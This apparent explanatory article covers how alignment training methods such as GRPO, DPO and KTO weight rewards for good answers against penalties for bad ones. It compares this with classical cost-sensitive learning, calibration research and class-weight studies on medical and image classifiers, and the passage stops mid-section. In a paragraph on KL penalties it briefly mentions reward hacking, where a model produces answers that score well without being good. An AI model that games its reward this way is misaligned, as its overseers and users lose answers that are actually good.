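# Weighting Positive and Negative Signals in Alignment Training

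## How training rewards good answers and penalises bad ones

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers use alignment training to make its answers more helpful, more accurate and less harmful. Most methods combine a positive signal, the part of a training update that makes a preferred or correct answer more likely, with a negative signal, the part that makes a dispreferred or wrong answer less likely. The two signals can differ in strength. For example, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave each wrong answer ten times the weight of a right one.

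Machine-learning researchers faced a similar choice long before chatbots. Cost-sensitive learning is the study of classifiers for which some mistakes are worse than others. For example, missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. A related field deals with class imbalance, where one class is much rarer than another in the training data. How far the results of either field apply to language models depends on what the weights multiply during training, which varies between methods more than the words "reward" and "penalty" suggest.

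### Where the signals come from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It produces an answer by drawing a token, appending it to the text and repeating. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. This product is tiny, so practitioners work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the token log-probabilities. In reinforcement learning notation, the model is a policy, π, and log π(y|x) is the log-probability of answer y to prompt x. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so training cannot raise some without lowering others.

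Feedback determines which answers training makes more likely. In preference data, a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Other feedback marks a single answer as approved or disapproved, like a thumbs-up in a chat window. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer against a known solution or a set of tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

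Checked answers and single labels sort directly into good and bad, but preference data needs another step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a second network that scores any answer, to the recorded comparisons. The language model then writes new answers and is updated according to their scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs. A third option is to split the pairs into single examples. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *KTO*, which presents a method for training on approve-or-disapprove labels. They turned n pairs into 2n examples by counting every winner as good and every loser as bad. They acknowledge that this assumption is naive, since the worse of two answers may still be good.

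### The weighted update and its two ratios

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces a large family of training methods to one product: a number that scores the answer, times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. The gradient is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters so that the answer becomes more likely. A positive score moves the parameters along it and a negative score moves them against it. If every good answer has the weight w₊ and every bad answer the weight w₋, the update is

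change in parameters ∝ w₊ · Σ ∇log π(good answer | x) − w₋ · Σ ∇log π(bad answer | x)

where each sum runs over the answers of that kind in the batch.

Two ratios describe the balance between the halves of this formula. The per-response ratio, w₊/w₋, is the weight on one positive answer divided by the weight on one negative answer. The total ratio is the per-response ratio multiplied by the number of positive answers and divided by the number of negative ones. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) sorted more than two dozen training methods by the total weight on positive and on negative answers, which they call the positive and the negative mass. If a share p of the answers is correct, the positive mass is w₊p, the negative mass is w₋(1−p), and the total ratio is the first divided by the second.

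The experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows why both ratios are necessary. Their per-response ratio was 0.1. Before training, their main model answered 63.2% of the problems in the MATH test set correctly. If the share in a training batch is similar, the total ratio is 0.1 × 63.2 / 36.8, or about 0.17. After training, the model answered 76.6% correctly, which raises the total ratio to about 0.33. The total ratio nearly doubled because the model improved, even though the weight stayed the same.

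The opposite case arises with fixed datasets. When there is one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting each desirable example 10 to 15 times as heavily as each undesirable one. The desirable examples then have only 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones, so the large weight mostly offsets their scarcity. On evenly mixed data, a weight of 10 would give them 10 times the total weight.

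### Baseline and advantage

Raw scores make poor weights for updates. If a reward model gives every answer between 7 and 9 points, an update weighted by those points pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, including the bad ones, and which answers end up more likely depends heavily on sampling noise. Practitioners therefore subtract a reference level, called the baseline, from each score. The result is the advantage, which can be positive or negative and multiplies the answer's update. With a baseline of 8, an answer that scores 7 has an advantage of −1, so the update pushes its probability down.

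Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, is now common in RLVR. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the group's mean reward is the baseline. (The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which scales positive and negative advantages equally.) With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is p, the share of right answers, so right answers get an advantage of 1−p and wrong answers −p. Decugis and colleagues show that both masses then equal p(1−p), so the total ratio is 1 at any accuracy. The per-response ratio is (1−p)/p. On a problem that the model solves one time in ten, each right answer has nine times the weight of a wrong one.

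The table applies four common set-ups to a problem that the model solves 63.2% of the time.

| Set-up | Weight on a right answer | Weight on a wrong answer | Per-response ratio | Total ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards +1 and −1, no baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.72 |
| Rewards 1 and 0, no baseline | 1 | 0 | no negative signal | no negative signal |
| Rewards 1 and 0, mean baseline | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 1 |
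| Rewards +0.1 and −1, no baseline (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

The first two rows differ only in the reward the programmer chose for a wrong answer, and they are easy to confuse. Decugis and colleagues say they use rewards of 1 and 0, but the negative mass they list for REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest of these methods, is what rewards of +1 and −1 would produce. They also plot an "advantage ratio" that, for a second time, multiplies by the share of right answers and divides by the share of wrong ones. For the last row, this ratio would be 0.29, not 0.17.

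In one idealised case all four rows move the model in the same direction. Lambert gives the identity behind this: when the current model writes the answers, the gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero. Write g₊ for the average gradient over right answers and g₋ for the average over wrong ones. Then p·g₊ + (1−p)·g₋ = 0, and putting this into the weighted update leaves

expected update ∝ (w₊ + w₋) · p · g₊

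The expected update depends only on the sum of the two weights. A baseline therefore reduces noise without changing the expected update, because it takes from one weight exactly what it adds to the other. In this ideal case, a fixed per-response ratio between the weights, however lopsided, changes only the length of the step. Any further effect of unequal weights has to come from the ways in which real training departs from the ideal.

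Subtracting a baseline from the rewards leaves the update unchanged only when averaged over infinitely many answers from the current model. Zhu and colleagues drew eight answers per problem, and in practice the answers often come from a different model. If all eight are right, subtracting their mean reward produces no update, while rewards of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones push up the probability of all eight. Weights that change with the model's accuracy also change how much easy and hard problems count in training.

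### Whose answers, and how far the model may move

Training is on-policy when it uses answers sampled from the current model, and off-policy when an older or different model wrote them. Lambert notes that most reinforcement-learning methods for language models are derived for on-policy training but run slightly off-policy in practice. Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so developers commonly take one to four update steps on each batch, and after the first step the model has changed from the one that wrote the answers. In large asynchronous systems, the machines that generate answers may already be using an older copy of the model. DPO is off-policy by default, since its answer pairs are usually written before training begins.

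When training is off-policy, the identity above fails and the baseline is no longer neutral. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that adding a constant to the baseline can make training more cautious about answers that the data cover thinly. The negative signal also becomes harder to contain. In on-policy training, a suppressed answer stops appearing in the samples, so the push against it ends. But a fixed dataset keeps presenting the same bad answer, and the answer's log-probability can fall without limit. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), if rewards on such data are +1 and −1, the negative half of the update eventually causes degenerate behaviour unless something limits it.

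One such restraint uses a reference model, a frozen copy of the model usually taken at the start of the training stage. The objective becomes the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the reference, which measures how differently they distribute probability. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to its starting point. In RLHF, the penalty also guards against reward hacking, in which a model produces answers that score well without being good.

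The penalty can change the weight an answer receives. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method of early RLHF, subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, so an answer that has drifted far gets a smaller positive weight or a larger negative one. GRPO adds it as a separate term and leaves the advantages unchanged. Many RLVR systems now omit the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and Zhu and colleagues report that work on reasoning tasks uses either a very small β or none. Two experiments with the same total ratio may therefore differ considerably in how far the negative signal can move the model.

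### Asymmetries that nobody chose

A paper's description of its method usually gives the explicit weights, the mix of good and bad answers, the reward values and the baseline. Other details can also make training treat good and bad answers differently, but authors may not think of them as weights and so may not report them.

Clipping can treat right and wrong answers unequally. PPO and GRPO compare each token's current probability with its probability under the model that wrote the answer. Once a token in a right answer has become more likely by a set margin, often 20%, the method stops pushing it up. It also stops pushing down a token in a wrong answer once that token has become less likely by the margin. The strength of the push is proportional to the ratio of these probabilities, and nothing caps this ratio in wrong answers. If other updates have made a token three times as likely as before,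 it gets three times the usual downward push in a wrong answer but no upward push in a right one. Some developers also set uneven margins on purpose, for example 20% downwards and 28% upwards.

There is direct evidence that answer length also affects the balance between positive and negative signals. A method that scores whole answers but updates token by token has to average over the tokens. GRPO originally averaged within each answer first, so every answer counted equally. Several later systems average over all tokens in the group, so longer answers count for more. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging over all tokens multiplies the total ratio of positive to negative signal by the average length of right answers divided by that of wrong ones. Wrong answers tended to be longer in the paper's experiments. If wrong answers averaged 1,500 tokens and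 right ones 1,000, a nominal total ratio of 1 would actually be 0.67.

Huang and colleagues compared token averaging and per-answer averaging on two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The training loss drifted well away from zero under token averaging, which indicates a lopsided update, but stayed close to zero under per-answer averaging. However, per-answer averaging gives each token in a long answer less weight, and neither rule performed better on both models. They propose averaging over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weighting each average by the number of answers in its group. With the smaller model and one of the two training sets, this gave a final accuracy of 47.0%, against 44.8% for per-answer averaging and 43.6% for token averaging. In other settings the gaps were smaller, and the new rule did not always perform best. The bias follows from arithmetic,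 but how much it harms performance evidently depends on the model.

Answers generated by an older version of the model can also upset the balance between positive and negative signals. In some asynchronous systems, the trainer has no record of the probability the older model assigned to each answer. Even when the advantages in a group sum to zero, the good and bad answers may then contribute unequally to the loss, because the current model assigns them different log-probabilities. *ASymPO* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a cause of unstable training.

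The shape of the loss also affects how much an example counts in training. KTO and DPO pass their scores through an S-shaped curve, so the gradient from an example shrinks once the model handles it well, even if its nominal weight stays at 1. The effective weight can also differ between two versions of the same method. The loss given by Zhu and colleagues uses the token's probability, whereas the version of their method in *AGPO* (2026) uses the log-probability. The gradient of the first equals the gradient of the second times the probability, so at the same nominal weight, a token with probability 0.01 gets a hundredth of the gradient under the first loss that it gets under the second.

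### Measuring the effects

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible outputs. It is zero when one output has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely. Falling entropy during training means the model is concentrating probability on fewer answers, which may or may not be a problem.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for a single problem, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one correct answer out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. The untrained model solved 63.2% of MATH problems with one attempt and 96.9% with 256. Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 if it concentrates probability on solutions the model already favoured.

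Calibration, the agreement between the confidence a model gives and how often it is right, is harder to define because the word has three senses. For a classifier, it refers to the output probabilities. About 80% of the photographs that the classifier gives an 80% chance of showing a dog should show one. Classical results on unequal weights concern this sense.

A language model's token probabilities are formally the same kind, since the model is a classifier over its vocabulary. But the probability of a sentence differs from the probability that it is true, because the same claim can be worded in different ways. For example, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" make the same claim and split the probability between them. Researchers often avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions, where each option is a single letter.

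The third sense is the confidence that a model states in words, as in "I am about 80% sure". That statement is a string of tokens, and a model can write "80%" with a probability of 0.99. The weighted update acts directly on token probabilities. It changes stated confidence only if the training answers contain such statements and the reward depends on them, or as a side effect of training on something else. A model may be well calibrated in one sense and badly in another, so applying a prediction about the first kind of calibration to the third requires a separate argument.

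## What cost-sensitive and imbalanced learning predicts

Classical work on unequal weights is mostly about binary classifiers, which are simpler than language models. A binary classifier takes a case, such as a chest X-ray, and outputs the probability that it belongs to the positive class, here pneumonia. Pneumonia is dangerous to miss and rare among X-rays, so this task has both unequal costs and class imbalance. Margineantu argues in *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?* that rare classes cause trouble mainly because errors on them have different costs. Practitioners also treat both problems the same way, by giving each positive example a weight of w and each negative example a weight of 1. In alignment training terms, w is a per-response ratio.

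### From costs to a threshold

Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, a false positive costs C_FP and a false negative costs C_FN. If a patient has pneumonia with probability p, treatment is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · C_FP. Withholding treatment has an expected cost of p · C_FN. Treatment is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

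Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule that also allows for costs of correct decisions. If missing a case of pneumonia has 99 times the cost of a false alarm, the threshold is 1/100, and a patient with a 5% risk should get treatment despite probably not having pneumonia. The rule can also be used to infer relative costs from a threshold. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) points out that a doctor who treats at a risk of 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

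Only differences between costs affect which decision is best. Elkan criticises a well-known credit dataset whose cost table assigns a bank a cost of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for turning away a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for turning away a defaulter. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the customer would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost. The table misstates the bank's costs, but correcting it doesn't change the cost difference between lending and refusing for either type of customer, so the bank should still lend when the chance of repayment exceeds 5/6. Subtracting a baseline from every reward in reinforcement learning relies on the same principle.

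A classifier that picks the more probable class has a threshold of 0.5. Elkan proves that a developer can move it to any other value t by multiplying the number of negative training examples, or the weight on each, by t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 0.01, the factor is 1/99, and giving each positive example a weight of 99 has the same effect.

### From weights to probabilities

Classifiers usually train on the log loss, which is −log q for a positive case and −log(1 − q) for a negative one, where q is the probability that the classifier gives. Take a group of cases that look alike, of which a share p is positive. With a weight of w on the positive ones, the average loss is

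−w · p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

This is lowest where its derivative with respect to q is zero, which means wp/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q). Solving for q gives

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 1 the best q is simply p, so an unweighted classifier that minimises its loss is calibrated. With w = 99 and p = 0.05, q is 4.95/(4.95 + 0.95), or about 0.84. The inverse recovers the original probability:

p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

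The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A weight of w multiplies the odds by w, here from 1:19 to 99:19, and so adds log w to the log-odds of every case.

The weighted classifier gives a probability above 0.5 exactly when the true probability exceeds 1/(1 + w), which is 1% for w = 99. So weighting during training leads to the same decisions as moving the threshold afterwards. Doing both applies the weight twice. A doctor who used the 1% threshold on the weighted probabilities would treat anyone with a true risk above about 1 in 10,000.

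Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, prove the formula for a wider family of loss functions that includes squared error. They tested it on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which had a pneumonia label, with weights equivalent to w = 1, 9 and 99. Without correction, only the equally weighted networks were calibrated, and the inverse formula restored calibration for the others. Each prediction was an average over 80 networks, which Caplin and colleagues think probably helped, since single deep networks are often overconfident for reasons unrelated to weighting.

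### Why a weight acts like a change in class frequencies

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive are the odds in the population multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often positive cases look like this one than negative cases do. Giving positive examples a weight of w multiplies the population odds by w and doesn't change the likelihood ratio. A positive example with a weight of 99 adds as much to the loss as 99 copies of it, so the classifier learns the probabilities of a population with 99 times as many positive cases for each negative one. If 1% of real patients have pneumonia, half of the patients in this imaginary population do. A patient whose real risk is 5% would have a risk of 84% there.

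King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, use this equivalence to save work. Their dataset on international conflict had 303,814 entries, one for each pair of countries in each year, and only 1,042 recorded a war. A researcher can keep every entry with a war and an equally large random sample of those without, fit a logistic regression, and then subtract a constant from the log-odds, in this case log(302,772/1,042), or about 5.67. The coefficients of the explanatory variables need no correction. If the balanced model gives a pair of countries a 50% chance of war, the corrected chance is 0.34%.

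Logit adjustment extends the correction to many classes. A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. Subtracting the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its logit gives the probabilities for a population with equally common classes, as *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) sets out. This adds 4.6 to the logit of a class with 1% of the data and 0.7 to that of a class with 50%.

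These corrections require that only the class frequencies differ between training and use. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, call this condition target shift. For example, pneumonia may become more or less common, but X-rays with pneumonia must look the same as before. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) warns that the condition can fail for rare classes, because the few training examples may not resemble later cases.

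### Why weights add no information

For any weight, the formula turns a larger p into a larger q, so the weighted classifier ranks patients in the same order as the unweighted one, ties included. Researchers call the ability to separate the classes discrimination and often measure it by the ROC-AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* (Maloof, 2003) compared resampling the data, moving the threshold and changing the costs in one domain. The resulting classifiers all lay on one ROC curve, which plots the share of positive cases found against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged.

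The argument depends on the classifier being flexible enough to give every kind of case its own probability. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights influence where. King and Zeng note that weighting can work better than a correction after training if the sample is large and the model has the wrong form. If the form is right, weighting uses the data slightly less efficiently.

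Decision trees are another exception. Elkan finds that class frequencies have little effect on how a tree grows but a large effect on pruning, the step that removes branches. When positive cases were rare, a popular algorithm often pruned the tree to a single node that classified everything as negative. Even so, Elkan recommends training on the data as they are, pruning little or not at all, and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities.

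Weights may even reduce what a model learns. At w = 99, a case with p = 0.2 gets a q of 0.96, and raising p to 0.5 lifts q only to 0.99, so a better estimate of p changes the output very little. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument and reports image classifiers for which such weights backfired.

Rare events can bias a model's estimates, but balancing the classes is the wrong remedy. King and Zeng show that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events in finite samples. For a simplified model with one predictor, they approximate the error in the log-odds as (π − 0.5)/(nπ(1 − π)), where n is the number of cases and π the average probability of the event. With 20 events in 1,000 cases, the estimated odds are about 2% too low. The error can be much larger in other models, but it shrinks as data accumulate. Allison (2012) therefore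 argues in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that the problem comes from having few events, whatever their share of the cases. HeTreats 20 events in 1,000 cases as a concern but 2,000 in 100,000 as plenty. Balancing the classes would multiply the odds by 49 in either dataset.

### Evidence from medical risk models

Medical researchers have tested these claims on models that estimate a patient's risk. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the original data and on data balanced by deleting common cases, duplicating rare ones, or creating artificial rare cases that lie between real ones (SMOTE). They used records of 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, about a fifth of which were malignant, and simulated 24 scenarios 2,000 times each.

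The main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to a model's log-odds to make its predicted risks correct on average. A negative value means the model overestimates risk. Balancing multiplies the odds by the ratio of negative to positive cases, so the reweighting formula predicts an intercept of minus the logarithm of that ratio. The table compares this prediction with the reported values, which are medians for the simulations.

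| Data | Share of positive cases | Intercept predicted by the formula | Intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Ovarian tumours | 19% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Discrimination hardly changed, with a ROC-AUC of 0.79 to 0.80 for the tumours under every method. Balancing did raise the share of cancers detected at a threshold of 50% from about 30% to around 70%, but lowering the original model's threshold to 19% had much the same effect. If doctors had used the balanced models to treat every woman with an estimated risk above 30%, the distorted risks would have made the result worse than treating nobody. In the simulations, re-estimating the intercept corrected the average error in nearly all scenarios, although models trained with artificial cases still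 gave risks that were too extreme.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and to more flexible models. The typical change in ROC-AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome (higher is worse), rose by 0.029 to 0.080. For example, duplicating the rare cases left the ROC-AUC of one model for undiagnosed diabetes at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162. Discrimination improved in only one instance, when deleting common cases raised the ROC-AUC of a model for low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91, but that model's Brier score also rose, from 0.016 to 0.118.

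Some of the flexible models did not follow the formula. In a dataset where 4.6% of the entries were deaths within 48 hours, balancing should have shifted the intercept by about −3.0. Deleting common cases did roughly that, moving it from −0.05 to −3.16, but duplicating rare cases moved it only to −0.91. In the blood-sugar model, duplication barely moved the intercept. This is probably because these models can fit their training cases very closely. Adding copies of a case that a model already classifies with near certainty changes little, while deletion removes cases the model would have learned from. Weighting a case acts like copying it, so weights should also lose their effect on a model that fits all its training cases.

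It is less clear how fully a correction after training can undo the damage. Andersen and colleagues did not test this systematically, but they cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) in which standard recalibration left some of the error. The formula corrects a shift in the odds, but it cannot restore deleted data or remove the influence of artificial patients. Experiments that weight the data instead of resampling it may therefore give better results.

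### Five predictions

Applied to alignment training, this work yields five predictions.

1. Weights that encode costs shift decisions by a calculable amount. A weight of w moves the threshold from 0.5 to 1/(1 + w). This is a theorem for classifiers that minimise their weighted loss.

2. Weights distort probabilities in a way that developers can correct afterwards. Dividing the odds by w undoes the distortion. This is a theorem under the same condition, but how close a trained model comes to the condition is an empirical question.

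3. The effect of weights fades once a model fits all its training data. If p is 0 or 1, the formula gives q = p for every w, which is simple arithmetic. That the fading extends to a trained network's behaviour on new cases is an empirical regularity.

4. Weights improve discrimination little and may harm it. For a fully flexible classifier with unlimited data, a theorem guarantees an unchanged ranking. For real models the prediction is an empirical regularity, with exceptions such as the blood-sugar model.

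5. Adaptive weights gain little over a well-tuned fixed weight. If an adaptive weight settles at some value and the loss has a single minimum, training ends where a fixed weight of that value would have led. Neural networks have many minima, and methods such as focal loss weight individual examples according to their difficulty. For language models this is an expectation about experiments, and it has the weakest support of the five.

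### Where the analogy is weak

A binary classifier that lowers the probability of pneumonia must raise the probability of no pneumonia by the same amount. The two-class formula does not account for a language model's many possible answers, where a penalty on one does not determine which others gain. Suppose a model gives 60% to one wrong answer, 30% to a second wrong answer and 10% to the right one. If training eliminates the first and the other two keep their proportions, the second wrong answer rises to 75% and the right one only to 25%.

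The objectives also have different optima. Weighted log loss is lowest at a probability between 0 and 1 that depends on w. Expected reward is highest when the model gives all its probability to right answers, whatever the weights. Adding a penalty of strength β for drifting from the reference model moves this optimum to between 0 and 1. With a reward of w₊ for right answers and −w₋ for wrong ones, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by exp((w₊ + w₋)/β). As in the idealised on-policy update, only the sum of the weights matters, so rewards of +0.1 and −1 have the same optimum as rewards of +1 and −0.1. Predictions about distorted probabilities therefore apply best to methods that train a model to classify, or to state a probability that the reward then scores. The threshold rule applies more widely, for example to a choice between answering and abstaining.

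Preference labels are also relative, since a losing answer may still be good. Each comparison supplies one winner and one loser, so the even split between the classes comes from the data format and doesn't reflect how common good answers are. A developer therefore has no real class frequency to use in correcting the probabilities.

Finally, a language model trained on its own answers changes the data it sees next, whereas a classifier's training set is fixed. Rising accuracy changes both the ratio of right to wrong answers and the makeup of each class, because easy mistakes disappear first and leave a different kind of wrong answer. This violates the assumption behind Elkan's correction for new class frequencies, which is that the cases within each class stay the same.

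## Class weights in image classifiers

Neural networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, so they are well suited to testing whether weights stop mattering once a model fits its data that closely. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with weight ratios as extreme as 256 to 1. Autor and colleagues used weights of 99 to 1 on chest X-rays and everyday photographs, and asked whether ordinary training followed by a correction would do better. Both studies used images and labels fixed in advance, which avoids the complications of a model that generates its own training data.

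### Weights that fade during training

Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network, a common design for images, on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Training lasted 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They tried 17 weightings, from 1:256 to 256:1 in powers of two, with nine random starting points each. The two classes had equal numbers of images, so the ratio between their total weights was the same as the ratio between the weights on single images.

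For a classifier with accurate probabilities, a weight of 256 on dogs lowers the threshold for labelling an image as a dog to 1/257, or about 0.4%. Early in training, the networks favoured the more heavily weighted class, but this preference shrank. After 1,000 epochs, the share of test images labelled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. Test accuracy was between 80% and 85% at every weighting.

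If a network is certain about every training image, the reweighting formula implies that the weights make no difference to those images. But the networks misclassified about one in six test images, and a classifier that reflected this uncertainty would still have changed many of its decisions on new images when the weights changed. The fading of the weights' effect is therefore a problem for a developer who wants some errors to count more than others on new cases, and it is not visible in the accuracy figures.

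Byrd and Lipton also checked whether the networks agreed on individual images. For an average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same label, compared with 78% of the random starting points at a fixed weighting. The final classifiers were clearly similar, although the comparison is not quite fair because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine runs, which removes much of the random variation.

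The same thing happened, but slowly, when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that it labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so the weights would have had a large effect on a model trained for the usual time. Short training may explain why earlier work reported benefits from weighting. One such study trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs, whereas Byrd and Lipton found that test accuracy could take up to 200 epochs to converge.

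Several changes to the training procedure affected the result:

- **Early stopping**, which ends training before the network has fully fitted the data, preserved the effect of the weights.
- **L2 regularization**, a penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters, restored part of the effect. Byrd and Lipton found this awkward, since the influence of a weight then depends on a penalty that developers choose for other reasons.
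- **Dropout**, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it, although developers often use dropout for the same purpose as L2.
- **Batch normalization**, which rescales the signals inside a network, seemed to preserve some of the effect. A deeper network with batch normalization still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, and the response disappeared without it. Byrd and Lipton could not say why.

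The weights still had little influence when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels. The flipped labels made perfect prediction impossible in principle, but the network could still memorise them. When Byrd and Lipton instead removed images from one class, the network favoured the other class, and weights that should have cancelled the imbalance did not. In the clinical models that Andersen and colleagues studied, deletion also shifted the models' probabilities more than duplication did.

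### Why fitting the data cancels the weights

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose there are two training images, each described by a single number: a dog at x = +1 and a cat at x = −1. The classifier's score is a(x − b), where b is the boundary between the classes and a sets how steeply the score rises. With an exponential loss, which behaves like the log loss when scores are large, and a weight of w on the dog, the total loss is

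w · exp(−a(1 − b)) + exp(−a(1 + b))

For a given a, the loss is lowest at b = −log w / (2a). With w = 256, the best boundary is −0.55 when a = 5 and −0.055 when a = 50. Raising a always lowers the loss further, so training keeps raising it and the boundary moves toward zero, the midpoint between the images. The weight still adds a constant to the score, as in the classical formula, but the rest of the score grows until the constant hardly matters.

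The midpoint is an example of the max-margin boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent reaches the max-margin boundary for any weights within fixed positive limits. The distance from it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so halving the distance can mean going from a thousand steps to a million. Weights that emphasise examples close to the boundary can make training faster. When the model cannot separate the classes, the weights permanently affect the solution.

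Xu and colleagues proved a similar result about the margin for neural networks as the L2 penalty approaches zero. The theorem assumes that the network separates the training data and that the loss has an exponential tail, as the log loss does. It also assumes that multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant, which excludes networks with bias terms (constants added to a unit's input). Many practical networks don't meet these conditions, so the theorem explains Byrd and Lipton's results more by analogy than directly.

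The explanation fits most of the findings on regularization. Strong L2 regularization and early stopping keep the parameters from growing without limit, as a cap on *a* does in the example, while dropout does not. Xu and colleagues do not explain the batch normalization results. They also considered weights that a second model learns during training. They expected these weights to settle at the same constant for every example, and a small experiment supported this.

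Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that the exponential tail of the loss matters more than the size of the network. If the loss instead falls as 1/m², where m is the score in favour of the correct class, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing m by 16, however large m becomes, because 256/m² = 1/(m/16)². In their experiments, losses of this type restored the effect of weights, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with a weighted log loss.

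Researchers have paid less attention to what weights do before their effect fades. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four types of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40 but did not begin to separate the rare ones until about step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

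Their simplified mathematical model gives the delay between a network learning its first and last distinctions, as a multiple of the time needed to learn the first. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, this delay is √R − 1 without weights. Suitable weights keep it below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, for any R. At R = 100, they reduce it from 9 to 0.29. The weights do not change the final classifier. The analysis uses squared error and describes performance on training data, so it explains faster learning but not better performance on new cases.

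### A replication with a different result for L2

In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cat-and-dog experiment with seven weightings from 1:128 to 128:1, 500 epochs and three random starting points. The weighted networks converged at around epoch 230, all labelling about half of the test images as dogs. L2 regularization again restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout did not.

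Vo then made one class up to 16 times as common as the other and weighted the classes to compensate. The weights did not correct the imbalance, and adding L2 regularization made no difference. This limits the earlier finding, because class imbalance is where developers most often want weights to work. Vo cautiously suggests that the two results may conflict because the training sets differed in size. The experiment used only three runs per setting and one L2 strength, 0.001, so it can't show that L2 never helps with imbalanced data.

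### Ordinary training followed by adjustment

The effect of class weights can fade over long training runs, but even with early stopping, weighting may not be the best way to account for costs. Autor and colleagues compared weighted training with training on the ordinary loss and then applying the reweighting formula to the predicted probabilities. They judged both methods by the weighted loss on test images, which weighted training is meant to minimise.

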